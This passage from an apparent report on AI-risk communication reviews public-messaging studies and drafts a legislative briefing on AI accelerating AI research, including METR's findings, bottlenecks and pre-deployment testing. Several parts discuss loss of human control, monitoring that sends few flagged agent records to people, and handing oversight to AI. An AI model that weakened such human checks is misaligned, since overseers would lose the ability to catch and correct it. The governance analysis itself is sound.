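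These results are useful to a designer, but they measure usability and appearance, not whether people could predict what would happen if more police forces adopted facial recognition. The Atlas isn't designed to teach that. It presents each use separately and has no controls that make one risk affect another. It would suit the first five minutes of a briefing, when the audience needs to know what the technology does. A presenter could then take one risk from the Atlas and draw the feedback loop behind it.

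### Simulated populations

In a newer kind of simulator, language models play the members of a population. Each simulated person gets a description and a situation, decides what to do, and may talk to the others. The simulation can produce patterns that nobody programmed, which makes this approach attractive for explaining how a population of AI agents might react to one another.

Li, Das and Shirado spent a year developing a simulator with a university's emergency preparedness team. It eventually had 13,000 simulated people, who moved around and communicated during emergencies at a large gathering. The preparedness team used the results to train volunteers and plan evacuations. The researchers recommend starting with situations that users can check against their own experience before moving on to unfamiliar ones. Early versions were useful even when they were wrong, because they prompted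 staff to explain things they knew but had never written down.

The tool lets users see feedback directly, for example when one person's warning sends others to another exit and creates a crowd there. But the researchers studied how the tool became useful to a particular team. They didn't compare it with a real evacuation of the same event, or test whether the staff understood crowds better than they would have after a talk.

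An AI company's rivals or a worried public would be harder to simulate than a crowd at a gate. Emergency staff know roughly how long a crowd takes to leave, but nobody has seen how the public responds to an AI that does most research. Language models also write fluent reasons for whatever their characters do, so a simulated voter's explanation for changing their mind may persuade an official more than a line on a graph would, even though the evidence behind it is no better. Designers should run the simulation many times and show how often each outcome occurred before letting anyone read what the characters said. They should also repeat it with a different language model, because 13,000 characters run on one model may all make the same mistakes.

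## Choosing arguments and wording for the public

Most people will hear about AI risk from a headline, a petition or a talk rather than from a role-play or simulator, and whoever writes it has to decide which danger to lead with and how to describe it. Since 2024, researchers have tested such texts on thousands of people, mostly measuring concern and sometimes asking whether people would act. None of the studies below tested whether people could predict how a feedback loop would behave.

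### Jobs, children and extinction

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, compared 18 short messages on six themes. It showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages. From each set, they picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about jobs scored highest on average and that messages about children also did well. Existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, came last. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

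This method ranks messages but doesn't show how strong any of them is. Even if none of the 18 would persuade anybody to act, one would still rank first. With only three messages per theme, a single weak one can lower the theme's average, as happened with mental health. The focus groups also give reason for caution about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

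Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons why warnings of extinction do badly. People avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to events unlike anything they have experienced. They add that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, which makes scenarios such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic and easier to dismiss. They did not test this claim on anyone who had read the scenario.

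A 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives some reason to doubt that growth bias is the whole explanation. METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4. But the public's median date for reaching 8 hours was 2037, while the experts' was 2030.

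Someone who expected growth from 1.5 to 3 hours in about eight months, and then wrongly continued it in a straight line, would have predicted 8 hours in 2029. The public's median answer was eight years later. The two medians may come from different people, but the gap suggests that many respondents expected progress to slow, or had some other doubt that explaining compounding wouldn't remove.

### Saying yes and signing

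Asking people whether they would act is a poor guide to whether they will. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. About 43% said they would sign a petition about automation and AI on Change.org, but only about 3% of the sample signed when given a link at the end of the survey. Having to visit another website probably put some people off, but a real campaign has to get people past the same step.

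The survey also contained an experiment. Before answering, people read one of three invented political statements about the economic effects of automation and AI, or no statement. The optimistic one promised new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one said that the future was uncertain and could bring both. The table shows the difference each made, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing:

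| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses or worries about work as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

Among people who read no statement, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic statement raised this to about 71%. It is less clear what people wanted politicians to do, because support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after all three statements, even the optimistic one. Raising the subject may have been enough to increase support.

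Greater demand for policy did not lead to more petitioning. Battiston and colleagues conclude that political statements about AI reduced mobilisation overall, and report that people who read an optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign. Yet the balanced petition attracted 52% of the actual signatures, against 36% for the pessimistic one. When people who had read no statement were only asked which petition they would sign, the two were almost level. A campaigner who relied on those survey answers alone could have chosen the less popular text.

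Telling people that AI will arrive soon also seems to have little effect on what they want from government. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions. The date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that concern about unemployment rose modestly across the three dates combined, while support for measures such as retraining and a universal basic income barely changed.

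The university's account gives no effect sizes, and it contradicts itself about the dates. It says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but also that only the 2060 date significantly increased their worry, perhaps because it was easier to believe. If the second claim is right, an early date may make a speaker less credible. Participants were told when AI would arrive but little about why progress might speed up, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to an explanation of the feedback loop.

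Support for a policy can also change without a rise in fear. In *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), some of the 1,041 working-age British adults in the study tried generative AI. They felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology more, but were more supportive of progressive social policy. Measuring concern is therefore not a reliable substitute for asking people which policies they support.

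### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts attention from biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called for people to stop discussing an AI "doomsday" while AI was already causing harm.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, present harms or the benefits of AI, or read none if they were in the control group. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single style so that only the content would differ. All participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely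 and serious each outcome was.

Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, although the smaller rise could be due to chance, given how many comparisons there were. The only hint that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop.

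This is good evidence that a reader who learns about extinction doesn't stop worrying about bias, but it answers only part of the critics' objection. People can give high ratings to both kinds of harm, while parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Ratings by individuals can't show whether discussion of extinction crowds out other risks in those institutions. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they didn't report those results in the article's main text.

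The finding is consistent with the Seismic Foundation's test. A message about extinction can be the least likely to make people act and still not reduce their concern about other risks. A writer can therefore include a catastrophic risk without expecting it to attract readers or make them less concerned about other risks.

### Adding counterarguments

A fair explanation includes objections, but they may change how people react. The research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. It asked how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or largely powerless, showed each person one argument, and then asked again. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the wording of the arguments. One is that people will build highly capable AI systems that pursue their own goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare,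 and so lose control of the future. The first objection listed is that it's unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

In the first round of polling described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people saw the objections as well as the argument. Afterwards, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 made no change. Several of those who lowered their estimates had called the argument fairly compelling. In the main round, without objections, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points). The objections are the most likely cause of the difference, but AI Impacts compared separate rounds and calls the polls "small and scrappy."

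The answer format also affected people's responses. Some people typed a number, others moved a slider, and others pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice. Button users gave much lower estimates before reading anything. Two of their buttons covered probabilities below 5%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Because the format alone can change people's estimates, an average change of about one point is hard to interpret.

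One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Asking people whether they found an argument convincing is therefore a poor way to test it, just as the economics students' belief that a diagram had helped them was a poor measure of whether it had.

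Of the arguments most relevant to feedback-driven risks, the one about the speed of change was among the best at raising estimates, and the one about many AI systems affecting one another was among the worst. With only about 45 people per argument, that order could easily change in another poll. The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included the claim that experts might put the chance of extinction at 5%, but the median participant had already said 11%. A commenter suggested that the lower figure had pulled people's estimates down. If so, quoting 5% to alarm an audience may reassure some people instead.

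Explainers still should not hide objections, because the audience may hear them later from somebody else and the strongest ones show what the outcome depends on. The same commenter proposed following each objection with a reply, an approach AI Impacts had not tested.

### An hour with a persuasive speaker

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 came closer to that format. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Then the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similar if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

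Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. That sounds like a 20-point change, but people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved by one of them, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose by 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The effect depended on how much they already knew:

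| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have moved most because the arguments were new to them. Two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to show a pattern. The audience was also unusual, since 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll of American voters in 2023. The study had no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt they should give a higher number. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study.

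Confidence rose too, by 0.3 on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among people with little familiarity. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had genuinely revised their beliefs. The increase could equally mean that an hour with one persuasive speaker made beginners too sure of themselves. The survey measured concern and confidence, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

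### Human-like language and frightening texts

Critics of AI coverage often object to phrases such as "the model thinks," which describe software as if it were a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such phrases affect readers. They analysed answers from 815 Americans without a computing background. Most read seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend products and films. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think," while another referred to the mechanisms behind them.

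This wording made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures, including who was responsible for harm and whether AI would replace workers. The evidence on the other measure was inconclusive. Repeated exposure over months could still have an effect that a single reading session does not have.

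A further 97 people read extracts about catastrophic risks, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet. Afterwards, their rating of AI's effect on society was 0.40 lower on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing had fallen by 0.32. A frightening text can therefore change opinions quickly, but reduced confidence in testing could be awkward for a campaign that wants the government to require more safety tests. Such a text should explain what tests can and can't detect.

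The effect on worries about losing control was inconclusive, and it is hard to interpret because people judged different statements before and after reading. The first were mild, such as that AI can influence opinions, and the later ones were stronger, such as that humans might be unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell by 0.14 among Doomsday readers and by 0.29 to 0.75 in the other four groups, probably because the later statements were harder to accept. The Doomsday text may therefore have increased this worry even though its readers' agreement fell.

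Hou and colleagues included only people who correctly answered at least seven of nine reading questions, such as what had happened to a Microsoft chatbot in 2016. Correct answers show that people had read the text, but someone could remember the chatbot without being able to explain how one AI model might speed up work on the next.

A leaflet can keep some uses of "learns" and "understands". But "AI improves itself" leaves out the engineers who use the model, the managers who decide how much testing to do and the computers it runs on. Someone who wants to know where a law could slow the feedback loop needs those details.

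### The dispute over near harms

One reason to lead with familiar harms is to gain political attention for AI. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that AI had not reached Americans' top 20 issues, though it was rising faster than any other in a January survey. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that if the public doesn't demand action, politicians will listen to the companies instead. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. A campaign can start from these existing worries.

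On this view, the resulting laws can also reduce greater dangers. Anger over a chatbot that harms a teenager might lead to compulsory testing, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could apply to more powerful systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy. They want campaigners to connect each harm to a broader reform, and don't claim that the wider benefits would follow automatically.

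The opposing case is that a campaign may win its demands while AI continues to speed up AI research as before. Parents who fear chatbots may win an age limit, and workers may win a retraining scheme, and the government can then say it has acted on AI. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that superficial measures could calm the public without making institutions better able to control AI. Support may also disappear if the near harm does. If hiring recovers, someone who joined a campaign to protect jobs loses that reason to stay, although the research loop may be getting stronger.

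Even a broad reform can miss the loop, as the 12-week testing law did in the earlier scenario by covering only public releases. Supporters who had heard only about dangerous products would have no reason to object to that gap. The table applies the same check to several measures:

| Measure | Near harm that could win support for it | Effect on AI speeding up AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits for chatbots | Harm to children | None |
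| Retraining for workers | Job losses | None |
| Safety tests before public release | Dangerous products | Little, if the company can use the model internally first |
| Safety tests before internal use | Less obvious to the public | Adds a delay before each model can help build the next |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Companies that conceal harm | No direct delay, but staff could reveal how fast research is speeding up |

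Those who want to talk about catastrophe can also point to *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war that affected opinion on nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War, whereas an AI takeover has no precedent. That distinction is reasonable, but one film isn't enough evidence to tell whether the lack of a precedent makes AI different.

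Some people would lead with present harms even if doing so had no effect on future ones, because they think present harms deserve priority. The criticism that age limits don't slow AI research therefore applies only to campaigners who use concern about children or jobs to reduce a different risk.

The evidence gives campaigners a good reason not to open with extinction, but not to leave out the feedback loop. The Seismic Foundation compared familiar harms with extinction, and an explanation of how AI speeds up research needn't mention extinction. None of these studies tested such an explanation against a message about jobs. Until one does, it makes sense to choose the measure first and then ask which harm it would reduce. A familiar harm is a good place to start if it and the loop both justify the measure, but the text has to explain the loop if that is the only justification.

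### One paragraph, two versions

A policy paper might describe AI speeding up AI research like this:

> AI developers increasingly use their models to help develop the next ones. This creates a reinforcing loop that could make AI progress too fast for safety testing and regulation to keep up.

Here is a version about jobs:

> If you are a new programmer, AI can already do some of the tasks you would have learned on. AI companies also use it to write their own software, which may help them release the next version sooner. That version could take over more of your work before you have time to retrain. You can ask your representative to fund training for people in your position.

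And here is one about the loop:

> AI companies use each AI model to help build the next. Suppose a model takes 12 months to build and then makes the work a third faster. The next would take 9 months and, if it gave the same boost, the third would take less than 7. Three months of safety tests would be a quarter as long as the work on the first model but nearly half as long as the work on the third, so companies would be more tempted to cut them. The boost may shrink as improvements become harder to find. You can ask your representative to make companies test each model before they use it to build another.

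Readers of the jobs version can see at once why the subject concerns them, and it uses the theme that did best in the Seismic Foundation's test. It is also shorter and needs no arithmetic. But a reader could skip its sentence about the loop and still agree with the request, which would help programmers without affecting the loop. Unless the request makes clear that the government should pay for retraining, it also risks confirming the focus groups' belief that retraining is the worker's own responsibility.

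The loop version lets readers work out cases it doesn't describe. If the second model gave no further boost, the third would also take 9 months. Its request for a test before internal use follows from the explanation, because the test would delay the next round of the loop. But it has no person for readers to identify with, and some will stop reading at the first calculation. The numbers are also invented, so a critic can fairly ask for evidence that the boost is a third.

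A reader who continues the sequence will also notice that the building times would never total more than 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months if every model gave the same boost. An endless series of models would then appear within four years, which is impossible, so the sentence saying that the boost shrinks has to stay even when an editor wants a shorter text.

A writer with room for both could open with the first sentence about programmers, then explain the loop and end by asking for earlier testing. The opening may hold the attention of readers who would otherwise skip the numbers, but some may feel misled when a text about their jobs ends with a request that does little to protect them. The jobs version is the better choice for a petition about retraining, but on a petition for tests before internal use, it could collect signatures from people who don't know why they are asking for the tests.

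## Briefing policymakers and testing whether they understood

Campaigners can ask AI companies to test each model before using it to build another, but legislators must decide whether to require it by law. Suppose a committee of 12 has ten minutes for a briefing on whether AI is speeding up its own development. The worked example below uses evidence published up to November 2026.

Ten minutes of speech is about 1,300 words. The passages the briefer reads aloud total less than half of that, which leaves time to draw the loop and answer questions.

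### Starting with the decision

> The bill in front of you makes companies test an AI model for safety before they release it. You have to decide whether they should test it earlier, before they use it to build the next model. The timing matters more if AI is speeding up AI research, because testers will then have less time for each model. I'll explain how the speedup works, how good the evidence is and what would happen if you chose wrongly.

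This opening tells members which facts to listen for. It also avoids an argument over words. As two researchers explain in a July note for METR (2026), some people call any feedback from AI to AI research "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people. Two members could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether it has begun. Plainer questions are easier to answer:

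| Question | Answer in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is AI doing more of the work of AI research? | Yes |
| Are AI models improving faster because of it? | Probably, at one company |
| Could progress keep accelerating without more people or computers? | Nobody knows |

The decision depends mostly on whether models are already improving faster. If they are, testers have less time whether or not the acceleration lasts.

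### The evidence for each arrow

The briefer can draw the loop with three arrows, giving the evidence for each before adding the next:

> AI capability → (+) research work done by AI → (+) useful research each month → (+, delay) AI capability

Most of the evidence for the arrow from capability to AI's share of the work comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic based the figures on Slack messages and other internal records (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*), so outsiders can't easily check them.

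The 26% is Claude's share of the work, which people can easily mistake for a speedup. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% as long, a speedup of about 1.35 times. If people spent as long supervising Claude as they used to spend on those tasks, there would be no speedup.

The next arrow, from AI's work to useful research, has the weakest support. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but the figure comes from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly because of its sample size and framing and because people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

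Other evidence avoids self-reports but still doesn't measure useful research directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. That growth suggests OpenAI finds the tools useful, but it doesn't measure what they produced. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, so a large increase in code can yield a much smaller increase in finished products.

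The last arrow runs from research to better models. METR published the most important evidence for it on 5 November 2026, after spending 11 weeks examining confidential data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that the models' test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but warned that this figure was uncertain.

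The 80% is the share of the increase in pace that came from the extra help from AI, not the share of the research that AI does. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without the extra help, the pace would have been about 1.18, so the help made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18).

This calculation helps with an apparent contradiction. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. A total speedup of 1.9, with 1.6 due to extra help from AI, is compatible with both statements. But METR's full range for the total is 1.3 to 3, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp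 of RSI?* At 3, the same calculation gives 2.1 for AI, which is more than double. AI's true effect could also be larger than these figures, because AI was already helping a little during METR's earlier comparison period.

#### How far to trust the new report

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR admits that readers must therefore rely on its judgement more than usual, according to the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. The test scores could also exaggerate the real improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

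Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the report, which came out about two weeks before the company planned to sell shares to the public. A company may well benefit if investors think its AI is improving itself. But a high estimate could also oblige Anthropic to do expensive work, because it has said that by the time AI doubles its pace of research, it plans to be monitoring everything in its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

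Committee members may hear a far more alarming account of the same report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That conclusion holds only if the acceleration continues, which the 1.9 figure can't show. The figure also happens to match the speedup that *AI 2027* gave for the end of 2026, but that scenario described the speed of software research, while METR measured how fast test scores rose.

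> Anthropic says its AI now leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, with people supervising. METR, an outside group, found that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and it thinks AI is the main reason. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public report, so we can't check that conclusion. We also don't know whether other companies have sped up as much.

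The briefing leaves out a September 2026 paper in which AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with researchers from AI companies, warned of a possible turning point. Their names might make members take the subject seriously but wouldn't help them judge any of the arrows.

### Mistaking a record for a speedup

Members are likely to have read about new models that broke records, and may take the records as evidence of acceleration. In September, before METR's report, Naam argued that the level of AI capability had risen while its rate of improvement had not. The level is a stock and the rate is the flow into it, so a steady flow is enough to produce new records indefinitely. These invented scores show the difference:

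| | Steady progress | Progress that speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 year | 115 | 115 |
| After 2 years | 130 | 130 |
| After 3 years | 145 | 158.5 |

The scores in both columns reach a new high every year, but progress speeds up only in the right-hand column, where the yearly gain rises from 15 points to 28.5, or 1.9 times as much. A briefer should therefore show the yearly gains as well as the scores.

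Naam and METR could both be right. METR's data included unreleased models from one company, and the average for public models could keep rising at its old rate while that company sped up. Members who want to know whether the whole industry is accelerating need comparable data from the other companies.

### What slows the loop

People are one of the main limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

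METR nevertheless found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that could slow progress over the next year. The two findings are consistent if people limit today's speed but companies can loosen that limit by giving AI more of the checking. Doing so would also remove a safeguard. Anthropic's monitoring system already flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and only about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

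Computing power is another limit. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI help speeds up research work without directly supplying more chips or data, so it must speed up that work by much more than double before overall progress doubles. That could be part of the reason employees feel 12 times as productive while test scores rise about twice as fast, though exaggeration probably explains some of the gap too.

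The time each loop takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless that time rapidly shrinks towards zero. A test before internal use would set a minimum time for each loop. If a company could build and start using a new model every 8 weeks, it would complete 6.5 loops a year. Adding a 12-week test to each loop would reduce that to 2.6. The real reduction would be smaller because the company could prepare the next model during the test, though it couldn't use the untested model to do so.

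#### How late a response could be

METR's report gives an idea of the time available. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. A 12-week test of the July model would have ended in October, about when the last of the three was ready. A new law takes longer. If it takes 18 months and Anthropic's models keep improving 1.9 times as fast as before, they will improve in that time by as much as they used to in 34 months.

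> If testers had started a 12-week test when Anthropic finished a model in July, the company would have trained two more by about the time the testers reported. If this bill takes 18 months to come into force, the company's models could improve in that time as much as they used to in almost three years. People still have to check much of the work, which slows it down, but the company can choose to let AI do more of the checking.

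### What would change the assessment

A briefer should say in advance which findings would strengthen or weaken the case. Otherwise, members may treat the next piece of news as proof of whatever they already believed.

| New finding | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores rise at their old rate for a year | The speedup was temporary |
| Other companies also speed up without faster growth in computing power | The change is not peculiar to Anthropic |
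| Independent reviewers see the redacted evidence and reject the 80% estimate | AI explains less of the speedup |
| AI completes major parts of model training research alone | Human time is becoming a weaker limit |
| Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15% | The loop may be strong enough to sustain its own acceleration |

The last row uses the threshold from Cunningham and colleagues, who put the recent figure at about 9%. METR's later report hints that the figure may have risen since. Employees' estimate of 12 times was double what they had estimated a few months earlier for a previous model, Claude Mythos 5. At the threshold of 15% a point, productivity doubles in about five points (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). If employees were right, and the newer model scored fewer than five points above Mythos 5, the loop would be over the threshold.

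Employees were probably too optimistic, and their productivity isn't the same as the whole company's. Even so, the committee could ask Anthropic for the difference in scores. Cunningham and colleagues suggest other figures AI companies could publish, including how they divide research spending between people and computing and what share of technical advances AI produces.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

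Some of these findings could take a year to arrive. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that governments sometimes need to act sooner. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when governments know less about it. If a risk spreads exponentially, delay can multiply the harm, while the drawbacks of acting early often grow only linearly.

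Waiting for better evidence can weaken the case for acting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early testing rule costs 10 units whether or not it is needed, and prevents 100 units of harm if AI research is moving faster than safety checks. The rule is worth having if the chance of that is above 10%. A year later, much of the harm may be impossible to prevent. If the rule would then prevent only 20 units, the chance would have to be above 50%.

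At a 30% chance, acting now gains 20 units on average (30% of 100, minus 10). If the committee instead waits and learns the truth within the year, it adopts the rule only if the danger is real, which gains 10 units in 30% of cases, or 3 on average. Acting now is much better, even though the alarm will be false 70% of the time.

This result depends heavily on the cost of the rule. If the rule costs 40 units instead of 10, acting now loses 10 on average and waiting is better. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that precaution fails a cost-benefit test, and reply that it can pass where risks spread quickly through closely connected systems. They don't estimate the cost of a false alarm for any AI rule.

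The downsides of acting early can't always simply be added together. If a rule slows only the companies that obey it, a less careful competitor may take the lead and make the race worse. Useful discoveries could also arrive later, and a false alarm could make the public less willing to believe the next warning. An advocate of the rule can make almost any downside look acceptable by assuming a large enough disaster. It is more honest to show members how likely the disaster must be for the rule to break even, and let them debate the downsides and harms assumed in that calculation.

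Companies will also respond to the rule. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that regulation often moves harm elsewhere because companies adapt to the legal categories. A company could avoid a test required before "internal use" by doing research with an unfinished model or by moving the work abroad. Paz recommends that regulators monitor the effects of each rule and revise it in response. For this bill, the regulator could track how long companies wait before using a model, as well as whether they have filed a test report.

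Regular reviews would limit the harm from a false alarm. An automatic expiry date would be riskier, because the rule could lapse while the loop was still running. Kolt and colleagues see advantages in letting regulators respond to new information without specifying in advance exactly what should trigger action. The findings in the table could therefore trigger a review without automatically changing the law.

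> If you require earlier tests and the speedup fades, you will have delayed companies for little benefit. If you wait and the speedup continues, the tests may come too late to help. You could require the tests now and review the rule every six months, or you could start by making companies report how fast their models are improving, which would cost less but wouldn't slow anything down.

### Questions to test understanding

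Members should answer three questions in writing before the briefing, just after it and about six weeks later. The numbers in the questions should change each time, but the versions need to be equally difficult. The briefer can check this by trying them on other people first.

> **Mechanism:** A company's AI models start improving twice as fast. The company has just doubled its number of chips, and its researchers use AI no more than before. Is this good evidence that AI is speeding up its own research?

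The answer is no, because the extra chips are a more likely explanation. Someone might reply that income from earlier AI models paid for the chips. That is also correct if they explain it, because it describes a different feedback loop, which runs through the company's income.

> **Delay:** A company finishes a new AI model every 6 weeks and starts using each one immediately. A safety test takes 14 weeks. When the results for one model arrive, how many newer models has the company finished?

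The answer is two, which the company finished in weeks 6 and 12. People who answer "none" probably assumed that development stops during the test.

> **New case:** A factory has one robot, which can build another in a month. Every new robot can do the same. Each one needs a motor, and the only supplier makes 100 motors a month. What happens to the number of robots?

The number of robots doubles every month at first, then grows by 100 a month once motors run short. Members who say it doubles forever have learned that feedback loops grow but not that something can limit them. Those who say it levels off have confused adding the same number of robots each month with having the same total each month. This question is the hardest to answer by repeating the briefing, which never mentions robots or motors.

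The person marking the answers should use a list of acceptable answers and not know when each answer was written. On a separate page, members can rate how worried they are about AI, from 0 to 10, and say whether they would vote for earlier tests. If a member's answers improve but they become less worried, they may have learned what slows the loop. If worry rises while the answers stay the same, the briefing has alarmed people without explaining much.

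### How many people a test needs

To measure the effect of the briefing itself, an experiment would randomly assign people to hear either the briefing or the same facts without the explanation of the loop. Suppose 40% of the comparison group and 55% of the briefed group would answer the new case correctly. The number needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45)/(0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170

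The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless briefing would appear to make a difference in 5% of such experiments. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it really is 15 points. The expression in the middle measures how much the answers vary from person to person.

Detecting a small effect takes far more people because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A rise from 40% to 70% would take about 40 people per group to detect, but a rise from 40% to 47.5% would take about 680. If a third of the participants didn't reply six weeks later, the experiment would need to start with about 255 people per group to end with 170.

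Fifteen committees of 12 would be too few for each group, because members of the same committee talk to one another and often have similar backgrounds, so their answers give less information than those of 12 unrelated people. If the correlation between their answers is 0.05, the number of people needed in each group rises by a factor of 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.55, to about 264, or 22 committees. It would be easier to test the briefing on individual officials, councillors or legislative staff. They may not respond exactly as legislators do, but they can show which version is worth taking to the committee.

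### What a dozen answers can show

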